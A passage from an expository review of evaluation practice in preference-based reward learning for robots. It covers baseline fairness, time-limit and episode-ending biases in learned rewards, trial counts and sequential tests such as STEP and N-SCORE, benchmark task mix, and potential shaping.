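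Researchers can instead choose settings using held-out comparisons, which a real user would also have. Torne's group selects a reward model by its accuracy on such comparisons. This avoids tuning directly on the hidden reward, but it uses labels that could have gone into training, and high preference accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy.

### What "state of the art" means

A claim to beat existing methods applies only to the methods, data and budget the paper tested. PAWS averaged 78.3% on Meta-World with 500 comparisons, 4.8 points ahead of Preference Transformer. With 50 comparisons, its better version led by only 1.5 points, and both versions did worse than behavior cloning on the drawer-opening task.

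The choice of recordings also helped PAWS, which gives every step in a clip the same weight. Equal weights work best when each clip is consistently good or bad, as most probably were here because the researchers collected them from four policies of different skill. They say single-step weights would probably do better if the clips came from an expert with random noise added to each action, as in some earlier work. They argue that their data are more realistic because people also differ in skill. The rival methods used settings recommended in a paper that had added such noise, so those settings may not suit the new recordings.

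The most informative baseline in *PAWS* is a version of its own method that weights single steps instead of whole clips. With 500 comparisons, this version succeeded in 67% of attempts and the full method in 78%. Both learned from the same preferences with the same kind of network, so the 11-point difference is good evidence that weighting whole clips helps on these data.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) make a more cautious claim about learning from rankings. They ask GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, to rank three, four or five pictures of a robot arm by progress on the task. They then fit a reward to the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining picture. If the learned rewards of three pictures are 3, 2 and 1, Plackett-Luce gives a probability of 0.67 to choosing the best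 picture first and 0.73 to choosing the second best next, so the correct ranking has a probability of about 0.49.

In each of three Meta-World tasks, at least one of the new method's three ranking sizes reportedly did about as well as the other methods or better. But the new method was tested in three versions per task, while each pairwise baseline was tested in only one. If all the versions were equally good and their results differed only by luck, the best of three would beat a single baseline 75% of the time in any one task, and 42% of the time in all three.

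Another baseline splits the same rankings into pairs and fits them with the Bradley-Terry formula instead of Plackett-Luce. It makes the same number of requests to the AI model and gets the same kind of answer, so the comparison isolates the effect of the formula. One or the other of these ranking methods had the highest average success in two of the three tasks, so rankings may be useful even if the Plackett-Luce formula adds little.

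Katkuri and colleagues also tried a ranking version that makes one request per training round, while their two pairwise baselines make four and eight. Counting requests understates what the ranking version uses, because each of its requests contains five pictures instead of two and yields ten implied comparisons.

Tables of reward learners often leave out strong controllers that don't learn a reward. For example, π0.5 nearly always succeeded in Kingetsu's tests after training only on human demonstrations. FPL's real-robot policies start from π0.5, so part of their skill comes from its earlier training. The best reward learner in a table may therefore not be the best robot controller available, especially for tasks that people can demonstrate well.

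## How do time limits and episode endings distort results?

A learned reward can rank every pair of clips correctly and still produce a robot that never finishes its task. Comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine the constant added to the reward at every step. If this constant is too high, the robot gets more reward by staying in the episode until time runs out, and if it is too low, by ending the episode quickly, even by crashing.

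### Endings and cut-offs

Some episodes end because of an event in the task, such as the robot reaching its goal or hitting someone. Others end only because they reach a time limit, which researchers often set so that the simulation restarts regularly and the robot sees more varied situations.

The difference matters in training. To judge an action, many algorithms add the reward it earned to an estimate of the rewards still to come. After a true ending nothing more will come, so the estimate should be zero. After a cut-off the robot would have carried on, so the algorithm should keep its estimate. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes treating such cut-offs as true endings as a common mistake. Suppose a robot loses one point per step and is ten steps from its goal when the clock stops. If the algorithm counts this as an ending, the ten remaining penalties disappear, and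 dawdling looks cheaper than it is. (When the deadline is real, as with a closing lift door, counting it as an ending is correct.)

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that keeping the estimate of future reward when a time limit cuts off an episode significantly improved results for simulated walking robots, and that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Two papers that name the same algorithm and time limit may therefore have trained their robots differently.

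### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding a constant *c* to every step's reward changes no preference between two clips, A and B, that both last L steps, because it cancels out of the difference between their returns:

(R(A) + cL) − (R(B) + cL) = R(A) − R(B)

Preference accuracy therefore stays the same too. *SP3O* notes that most existing work assumes people compare clips in this way, by undiscounted return.

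Over a whole episode of T steps, adding a constant *c* to the reward at each step changes the total by *c* × T, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. This does no harm if every episode has the same length, but most navigation and manipulation tasks end when the robot succeeds, so their episodes vary in length.

For example, suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step plus 1 for finishing, and episodes are limited to 100 steps. Finishing at step 20 earns 20 × 0.1 + 1, or 3. Loitering until the limit earns 100 × 0.1, or 10, so a well-trained robot times out in every episode. If we subtract 0.2 from every step, finishing earns −1 and loitering earns −10, so the robot finishes. Both reward functions match the teacher's preferences on exactly the same comparisons. Discounting narrows the gap but may not close it. At γ = 0.95, the original reward still gives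 1.99 for loitering and 1.66 for finishing.

The constant can even look like a social preference. In the corridor with *b* = 0.5, driving straight ahead takes 10 steps and returns −5.5, while waiting for the person takes 13 steps and returns −6.3. Adding 0.3 to the reward at every step changes the returns to −2.5 and −2.4, so the robot now waits. The robot looks more considerate, although the penalty for coming close to someone has not changed.

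Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that researchers commonly choose the constant without discussing what their choice assumes. Christiano's team normalized the learned rewards, PEBBLE limits them to a fixed range, and Hejna and Sadigh penalize large values. If a method shifts the rewards to average zero over the recordings, and most recorded steps are far from the goal, then steps close to the goal have positive rewards. The robot may then collect more reward by staying near the goal than by reaching it.

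### What happened with human answers

Knox's group studied the problem in a small delivery game. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing one or two points per move on most roads. It gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the episode. People recruited online compared clips of three steps each. In each of the first 1,437 comparisons, the two clips had the same number of moves that did not end the episode.

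The researchers fitted a reward to these answers with the usual formula and computed the best policy for it. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, this policy scored −12.7. They then collected more answers, including some for pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other. When they split all 1,812 answers into five or ten parts, the formula led to a near-optimal policy from every part. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score returned to −12.7. This is strong evidence that the missing information about episode length caused the failure, although the game is far simpler than a robot task.

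The group's alternative is to assume that people judge a clip by its regret instead of its return. Ignoring chance events, a clip's regret is

regret = V(start) − (R(clip) + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a given position. Suppose every move costs one point. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the usual formula predicts a coin toss, but their regrets are 0 and 4. If every move earned a point instead, approaching the goal would be the mistake. The constant therefore affects which clip people should prefer, and their answers contain information about it.

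With the first 1,437 answers, the regret model scored 0.999. It also predicted held-out answers better, with an average loss of 0.573, against 0.620 for the usual formula and 0.693 for guessing. Its drawback is that V depends on the reward, so the learner has to keep estimating the best policy while it fits the reward. The researchers leave more complex tasks for future work.

A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines why the usual formula often works anyway. If people answer by regret, fitting the formula gives roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. The best action in every situation should then score exactly zero and the others less, and training on these scores gives the right policy. Fitting errors can push the best action's score away from zero, and the damage depends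 on the highest-scoring loop, a path that returns to its starting point. If any loop's total is even slightly above zero, the robot can keep increasing its score by repeating the loop until the time limit.

### The same bias in learning from demonstrations

Methods that train a classifier on demonstrations have a similar problem. If D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, the reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, and the reward ln(D) is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the episode ends. The first reward therefore encourages the robot to prolong the episode, and the second encourages it to end the episode early, whatever the expert did.

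Their example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from start to midpoint to goal, while the robot returns from the midpoint to the start once before going on to the goal. The move from start to midpoint makes up half of the steps on both paths, so an ideal classifier gives it a D of 1/2. The move from midpoint to goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the robot's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never moves backwards, so that move has a D of 0. With the always-positive reward, the three moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the robot's detour earns 2.44.

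*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) generalizes the argument. Suppose the robot receives one point for each step the expert would take and nothing for other steps. One step from the goal, it can finish and receive one point. If there is no time limit, it can instead alternate between wrong and right steps forever, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²). This return exceeds 1 once the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and is about 50 at γ = 0.99.

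An always-negative reward works well if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. In Jena's simpler grid tasks, the robot learned to reach the goal even with the discriminator's output D fixed at 0.5, so its success did not depend on the demonstrations. The same reward led to poor policies in tasks that also ended when the robot touched lava or opened the wrong door. Collisions end many crowd simulations, so an always-negative reward could lower a robot's timeout rate by making it crash more often.

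### Two tasks that expose the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small diagnostic tasks, two of which test for this bias. In both, the robot can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state, which ends the episode. The robot gains 1 point per step in EarlyTerm+, so it should stay, and loses 1 point per step in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can.

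The experiments covered three implementations of GAIL, a classifier-based imitation method, and one implementation of the preference-learning method by Christiano's team. Each ran with 15 seeds.

| Method | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, first two implementations | As good as the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, third implementation | Worse than random | As good as the expert |
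| Preference learning | From random to expert level, depending on the run | From random to expert level, depending on the run |

A researcher who tried only one of the tasks could conclude that a biased implementation works perfectly. In the preference-learning results, the comparisons could not determine the constant in the reward. Every step in a task has the same true reward, so any two clips of equal length are tied, and the answers contain no information about whether the agent should stay. The learned reward kept its random starting values, which happened to be right in some runs. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

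### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to give every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this for their simulated robots, and in video games they hid the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. Any constant added to the learned reward then changes every episode's total by the same amount. But the simulation has to continue after the robot succeeds or crashes, which is awkward after a collision with a person. Fixed lengths also leave the constant undetermined, so the problem returns if someone reuses the reward in a task that ends when the robot reaches the goal.

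Another remedy uses an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the robot enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Kostrikov's group let the classifier learn a reward for this state. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.05 per step there adds about 5 to the value of ending the episode, which can outweigh the gain from looping. Jena and colleagues object that the method requires changes to the environment and does not distinguish between endings. Reaching the goal and touching lava receive the same bonus if they lead to the same absorbing state.

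For preferences, Knox's group sets the absorbing state's reward to zero and includes clips that end early. If one clip ends after one step and the other continues for three, adding *c* to every real step changes the difference between their returns by 2*c*, so a person's answer now gives information about *c*. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also adds synthetic comparisons to reduce the problem, because the usual formula often failed even with answers from people trained to judge by return. Setting the absorbing state's reward to zero assumes that people value the time after an ending at zero, but someone whose robot could then start another job may value that time more highly.

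Neutral rewards, which can be positive or negative, are a third option. Jena's group use ln(D) − ln(1 − D), the same formula as Fu's group. Looping no longer pays in their idealized example, because each wrong step costs as much as a right one earns, and the reward did better than the alternatives in their tasks with several endings. But Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found that it failed on several standard walking tasks. The scores below are returns on a scale where the expert scores 1:

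| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, −ln(1 − D) | 1.101 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 1.101 |
| Neutral, ln(D) − ln(1 − D) | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.105 |
| Always negative, ln(D) | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 1.104 |

Episodes can end early in the first three tasks but not in HalfCheetah. The rewards perform differently only where the robot can affect the episode's length. As Kostrikov and colleagues suggest, the neutral reward probably fails because the classifier easily recognizes the robot's clumsy steps early in training, so most rewards are negative and the robot learns to end the episode.

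The always-positive reward probably benefits because staying upright is most of the task. But a positive reward is not enough by itself. Another of Wang's rewards, which never falls below 1, scored 0.562 on Hopper and −0.008 on Ant.

### Changing only the time limit

The time limit can change a success rate even when the policy stays the same. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance*, ran Meta-World's hand-written policies for 100 episodes. The policy for the Disassemble task succeeded in 50% of episodes with a limit of 150 steps and 91% with a limit of 200. The longer limit also raised the number of tasks with success above 90% from 42 to all 50. A learned policy that succeeds in 70% of Disassemble episodes within 200 steps could therefore look better than the hand-written one if a paper compared it with the 150-step result.

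A longer limit during training can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, where finishing earns 3 points, loitering for 25 steps earns only 2.5, so a robot trained with a 25-step limit should finish. With any limit above 30 steps, loitering earns more than finishing. A researcher who extends the limit to give a slow robot more time could therefore train it to never finish.

### What a paper should report

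A timeout rate is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The time limit in training and in testing, along with the time a competent policy needs. Success rates at several limits would show whether the robot is slow or stuck.
- Every event that ends an episode, and whether the same events end it in training, in the clips people compare, and in testing.
- Whether the training algorithm treats a cut-off as a true ending.
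- How the method sets the constant in the reward, what reward follows an ending, and whether any comparisons include clips that end early.
- Results from training on a reward of +1 for every step and on −1 for every step, with everything else unchanged.

The last item matters because, in a task that ends only at the goal, a reward of −1 per step already gives the robot an incentive to get there as fast as possible.

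## How many trials does a claimed improvement need?

Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% takes about 356 trials of each. Papers on real robots typically report 10 to 20, according to *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms. That is enough to detect only very large improvements. Even thousands of trials of one policy may reveal little about the method that trained it, because the same method could produce a much worse policy if training were repeated.

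### Why more test episodes are not enough

A preference-learning result can change for four reasons. New test episodes start the same policy from different positions. Training on the same data with a new seed gives a different policy. Using other clips or teachers changes the preference labels, and so the reward. A different set of tasks may suit a different method.

Suppose a method's policies succeed 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. Testing one policy in 1,000 episodes measures that policy's success rate with a standard error of about 1.4 points. As an estimate of the method's average, though, the result has a standard error of about 10 points, since the researchers may have trained an unusually good or bad policy. Testing ten policies in 100 episodes each also takes 1,000 episodes, but reduces the standard error to about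 3.5 points. The general formula is

variance of the average = (variance between runs) / K + (variance between episodes) / (K × E)

where K is the number of training runs and E is the number of episodes per run. More episodes per run shrink only the second term. A standard deviation of 10 points is also modest for this field, given the 41.5 points in Hejna and Sadigh's hopper runs.

Published error bars often reflect only the variation between episodes. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways of encoding a robot's actions, resamples its recorded successes and failures 10,000 times and calculates an interval from the spread of the resulting success rates. This interval doesn't account for how much the success rate might change in a second training run.

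An evaluation with many seeds can still miss variation between preference datasets. The eight runs in *Preference Transformer* all used the same preference labels, so the spread between them doesn't include the effect of asking different people or showing different clips. Knox's group checked for this variation by fitting rewards to separate parts of their preference data.

### How uncertain is one success rate?

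The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed one:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a robot succeeds in 6 of 10 trials, the interval is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 31% to 83%.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
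|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

The choice of formula matters, for example, when all ten trials succeed. Redrawing from ten successes always gives ten successes, so the resampling method gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval extends down to 72%.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task, so it treats its results for single tasks as rough indications and recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task. Its average over all tasks is much more precise, but only as a measure of performance on those tasks.

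The same formula works for training runs. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) have language models write the setup from which a robot learns, and they measure how often this produces a working policy. If 6 of 10 attempts succeeded, the interval for the success rate of the whole process would be 31% to 83%, which is closer to what a user of the method wants to know.

### The calculation behind 356 trials

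Two intervals can overlap even when one policy is really better, so analysing the difference directly is more informative. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* for two policies that flip and serve a pancake. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the second in 11 of 17. Assuming at the outset that every success rate is equally likely, they calculate an 11% chance that the second policy is better. If the counts were ten times as large, there would be almost no doubt that the first is better.

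To plan an experiment, researchers can calculate how many trials each policy needs:

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two success rates are p₁ and p₂, and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 60% and 70%,

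n = (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671)² / 0.1² ≈ 356

The number depends heavily on the gap between the two success rates. Telling a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes about 32 trials for each policy. If the better policy succeeds 80% of the time, it takes about 82, and at 65% it takes about 1,471. Twenty attempts per method were therefore plenty for the toast task in the FPL paper, where the success rates were 70% and 10%.

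Detecting a difference in rare events such as collisions takes many trials, even when the relative difference is large. Shi's group reported a halved collision rate, from 5.6% to 2.8%, but ran only 250 tests of each method. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 805 tests of each.

Researchers can save trials by starting both policies from the same positions. A pair of trials in which both policies succeed or both fail doesn't show which is better, so the analysis uses only the pairs with different outcomes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate. That number fits policies whose outcomes differ on about 30% of starting positions. If they differed on half, detecting the same gap would take about 96 pairs. For a 5-point gap, *PhAIL* estimates 600 to 1,500 pairs.

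Running this many trials on real robots is slow. The newsletter Understanding Robots reports that a startup with six robots needed a day and a half for 160 trials. At that pace, 356 trials of each of two policies would take almost a week.

### Stopping early with STEP

It is tempting to run ten trials, check for significance, and run ten more if the result is unclear. But each check gives luck another chance to produce a significant result, so the rate of false claims rises above 5%. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for small numbers of robot trials. It works as follows:

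1. The researchers choose a maximum number of trials per policy, such as 50, and an acceptable rate of false claims, such as 5%.
2. Before any trials, a program spreads this risk over the experiment. With 50 trials, it allows 0.1% per trial, so the total risk is at most 1% by trial 10 and 5% by trial 50.
3. For each trial number, the program calculates how often two equally good policies would produce each pair of success counts. It marks as many lopsided pairs as it can as stopping points without exceeding the risk allowed so far. It does this for a range of shared success rates, because nobody knows the true one.
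4. The researchers run each policy once, update the two counts, and look them up. They stop if the counts are a stopping point and otherwise continue. If they reach the maximum without a decision, the test gives no verdict.

In one experiment, two robot arms folded a towel. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a policy from the same training run. The early version succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the late version in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each version instead of 50. With a maximum of 500 trials, it would have stopped after 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the gap is large. The result shows that the later version was better, but not that longer training would help as much in another run.

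STEP was inconclusive on a harder comparison between two large robot models, Octo and OpenVLA, which put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. Snyder's group estimates that detecting a gap of this size would need a maximum of about 500 trials per policy, so the inconclusive result doesn't mean that the models are equally good.

They also compared two versions of Octo on three simulated tasks, running each version 500 times per task. STEP needed 392 of these 1,500 trials per version, while two older sequential tests needed 554 and 578. The paper's reported saving of "up to 32%" is relative to these older tests. Compared with running all 1,500 trials, STEP saved 74%, but that figure depends on how many trials the researchers would otherwise have run.

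### Testing partial progress

STEP handles only success and failure. Its 2026 extension, N-SCORE, accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subgoals a robot completes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

1 + s × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

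where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets using earlier trials only. If s is 0.5 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.2. If the scores are reversed, it shrinks by a factor of 0.8. The test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20, which would take 17 pairs in a row like the first one.

A threshold of 20 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to at most 5%, however often the researchers check the results. The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the new policy is no better, the gambler can expect at most to break even, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

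The researchers applied the test to recorded trials from an earlier study of ten tasks, half in simulation and half on real robots. The study compared policies first trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task.

| Trials needed | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial progress | 598 | 286 |
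| WSR, an older sequential test, partial progress | 604 | 260 |

Most of the further reduction in trials compared with STEP seems to come from scoring partial progress, since the older WSR test did about as well with the same scores. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage over WSR on some other data, such as close comparisons of reinforcement learning algorithms.

The number of trials needed also depends on whether the evaluation measures partial progress or success. In an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE found a difference in progress after 29 trials per policy, but none of the tests found a difference in success after all 50. A robot may get further through a task on average without finishing it more often, so a difference in progress does not establish a difference in success.

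### Making the trials comparable

All these calculations assume independent trials and the same conditions for both policies. Kress-Gazit's group gives an example of how this can fail. They tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the whole difference came from the other two. Twenty-five trials from five arrangements give less information about new arrangements than 25 trials that each start differently.

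After a reorganization of the lab, they retested the first policy from four of the same arrangements. It failed in all eight trials, although it had succeeded in 13 of 20 from those arrangements before. If they had tested one policy before the reorganization and the other after it, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the reorganization for a difference between methods.

To avoid this, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. An overlay on the camera image can help the evaluator put objects back in the same places. The people who recorded the demonstrations should not run the evaluation, because they know how to set up the scene so that the robot does well.

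They also recommend writing down the success condition in advance and having someone other than its writer apply it. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted this as a failure and one as a success.

Their reporting standards call for the number of trials, the starting conditions and how they relate to the training data, the test dates, a statistical analysis, and a description of the failures. In one test, two policies placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, a difference too small to show which was better. But the first policy's failures were mostly in grasping or holding the bar, while the second always picked it up and sometimes put it in the wrong place, so a developer would have to fix different problems in each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* objects that the recommendations set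 no minimum number of trials, and suggests about 100 for reporting a single success rate.

### Combining many runs and tasks

With several seeds and tasks, an average can depend heavily on a few extreme runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean and performance profiles in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The interquartile mean removes the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A performance profile shows what share of runs reaches each possible score.

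Suppose eight runs of method A score 10, 62, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76 and 95, and eight runs of method B score 40, 45, 65, 70, 72, 77, 90 and 95. Both have an interquartile mean of 71, but their profiles differ:

| Share of runs scoring at least | 50 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Method B | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Someone who can train several policies and keep the best should prefer B, while someone who can train only once and needs a score of 50 should prefer A.

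To combine results from several tasks, researchers put the scores on a common scale and pool the runs. They estimate uncertainty by resampling whole runs within each task, which includes the variation between seeds that resampling episodes leaves out. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the pooled runs, so it can hide consistent failures. If a method fails completely on two of ten tasks, those runs fall into the lowest quarter and are left out of the mean, though they still appear in the performance profile.

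### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, briefly led the leaderboard of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 manipulation tasks. Understanding Robots examined the results by task and found that Astra did poorly at precise movements but very well at tasks that need knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. The best specialized robot models had the opposite strengths. If the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that need precise movements, another model might have come first. RoboDojo has since separated systems like Astra from specialized robot models on its leaderboard.

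The mix of tasks can change which model has the higher average. In an invented example, model X succeeds in 90% of attempts at reasoning tasks and 20% at precision tasks, while model Y succeeds in 40% and 60%. With 21 tasks of each kind, X leads 55% to 50%. With 17 reasoning tasks and 25 precision tasks, Y leads 52% to 48%. Running more episodes would measure each average more precisely, but the ranking would still depend on the mix.

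Letting many people choose the tasks can reduce the influence of a fixed list. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities set up their own scenes and tasks for a Franka arm. A server picks two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator runs both from closely matched starting conditions, scores their progress from 0 to 100, and says which was better and why. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for differences between tasks turns the preferences into a ranking.

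In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To get a reference ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in total. They then tested a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. It reproduced the reference ranking less reliably than the pairwise comparisons, which gave a good ranking after about 100 comparisons.

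The comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference ranking is based partly on RoboArena's own pairs, while the conventional evaluation used other tasks. Still, a general-purpose robot has to work on tasks its developers did not choose, and the conventional ranking was a poor predictor of performance on those tasks.

RoboArena's original results had no confidence intervals. Snyder's group applied the N-SCORE test to the progress scores of four RoboArena policies and could distinguish all four, but this took 1,419 trials. A hundred comparisons may therefore be enough to rank policies roughly correctly, but not to be confident in every position.

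Hiding the policies' names also doesn't prevent all manipulation. The itcanthink blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. If a team abandons comparisons that are going badly for its own policy, the remaining ones make the policy look better than it is. RoboArena now marks policies with too few comparisons for a reliable rank.

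## Does a high success rate show that the learned reward is right?

A high success rate shows that a policy works under the test conditions. It is much weaker evidence that the learned reward is right, because a robot can succeed with a wrong reward or fail with a right one. High preference accuracy doesn't show that the reward is right either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for three simulated robot-arm tasks. These rewards ranked 93% to 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but policies trained on them succeeded in 1% to 60% of attempts.

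### Reward errors and training errors

For the purpose of training a robot, a learned reward is right if the policies with the highest return under it also have the highest true return. Policy training works if it finds one of those policies or comes close. Either can go wrong without the other:

| | Training works | Training falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Right reward | The robot succeeds | The robot usually fails, but the reward is still usable |
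| Wrong reward | The robot does the wrong thing well, and succeeds only if the test misses the error | The robot usually fails, but can succeed by luck |

Suppose the true *b* in the corridor is 2, so waiting is best. If the learned *b* is 0.5 and training goes well, the robot drives straight on and passes within half a metre of the person. The episode counts as a success if the robot touches nobody. If the learned *b* is right but training goes badly, the robot can still time out. A wrong reward and poor training can also produce good behaviour together. The robot might start by copying a cautious driver, and training might stop before it discovers that driving on scores higher under the learned reward.

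A high success rate is evidence that the learned reward is right only if right rewards lead to high success more often than wrong ones do. Suppose half of a method's learned rewards are right, and that right rewards lead to a high success rate 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. A high success rate then raises the probability that the reward is right from 50% to 67%, and a low one reduces it to 25%. If wrong rewards also lead to high success 80% of the time, as can happen with offline datasets where the reward hardly matters, a high success rate leaves the probability at 50%.

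A policy can also fail in a new situation because of what it learned, even when the reward is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot arm learned to pull a book off a shelf by copying demonstrations, without any reward function. It succeeded in only 44% of attempts because it often chose which way to pull based on the white background rather than on whether another book lay on top. A better selection of demonstrations raised success to 84%.

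### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Even perfect behaviour is consistent with many rewards. A reward of zero for every step makes all policies equally good, so it fits any demonstration. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy. More data does not solve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

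People reveal what they want only where their actions make a difference. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the demonstrators earn one point for each step in the good state. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in another, so a learned reward with the wrong sign, which penalizes the good state, explains the behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the robot can choose to stay in the good state, a policy trained on the reversed reward keeps leaving it and loses about 4.8 points of return.

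### Potential shaping

Some differences between rewards are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the reward changes as follows:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s and s' are the states before and after a step, a is the action, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero for states where the episode has ended. This change, called potential shaping, adds reward when the robot enters a state with a high potential and subtracts reward when it leaves.

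Suppose a robot has to deliver a cup, which can be on the table, in the gripper or at the target. The robot can pick the cup up and place it at the target, or push it straight there. Pushing earns less reward because it scratches the table. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 3 when the cup is on the table, 5 when it is in the gripper and 0 when it is at the target.

| Step | R | R' |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 |
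| Place it at the target | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Push it to the target | 6 | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 |

Picking up and placing the cup returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 under R'. Pushing returns 6 under R and 3 under R'. Both returns fall by 3, the potential of the starting state, so the better plan stays 3 points ahead. Any other plan's return also falls by 3, because R' adds each later state's potential when the robot arrives and subtracts it when the robot leaves.

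Comparing the two rewards step by step would be misleading here, because R' gives twice as much reward for pushing the cup as for picking it up, which could look like a preference for pushing.

A plain bonus can make failing at the task score higher than completing it. If the robot gets 4.5 extra points whenever it picks up the cup and loses none for putting it back, repeating the two moves forever returns 23.7, while delivering the cup returns 13.5. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that are not potential shaping. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward apart from potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number may lead to a worse policy.

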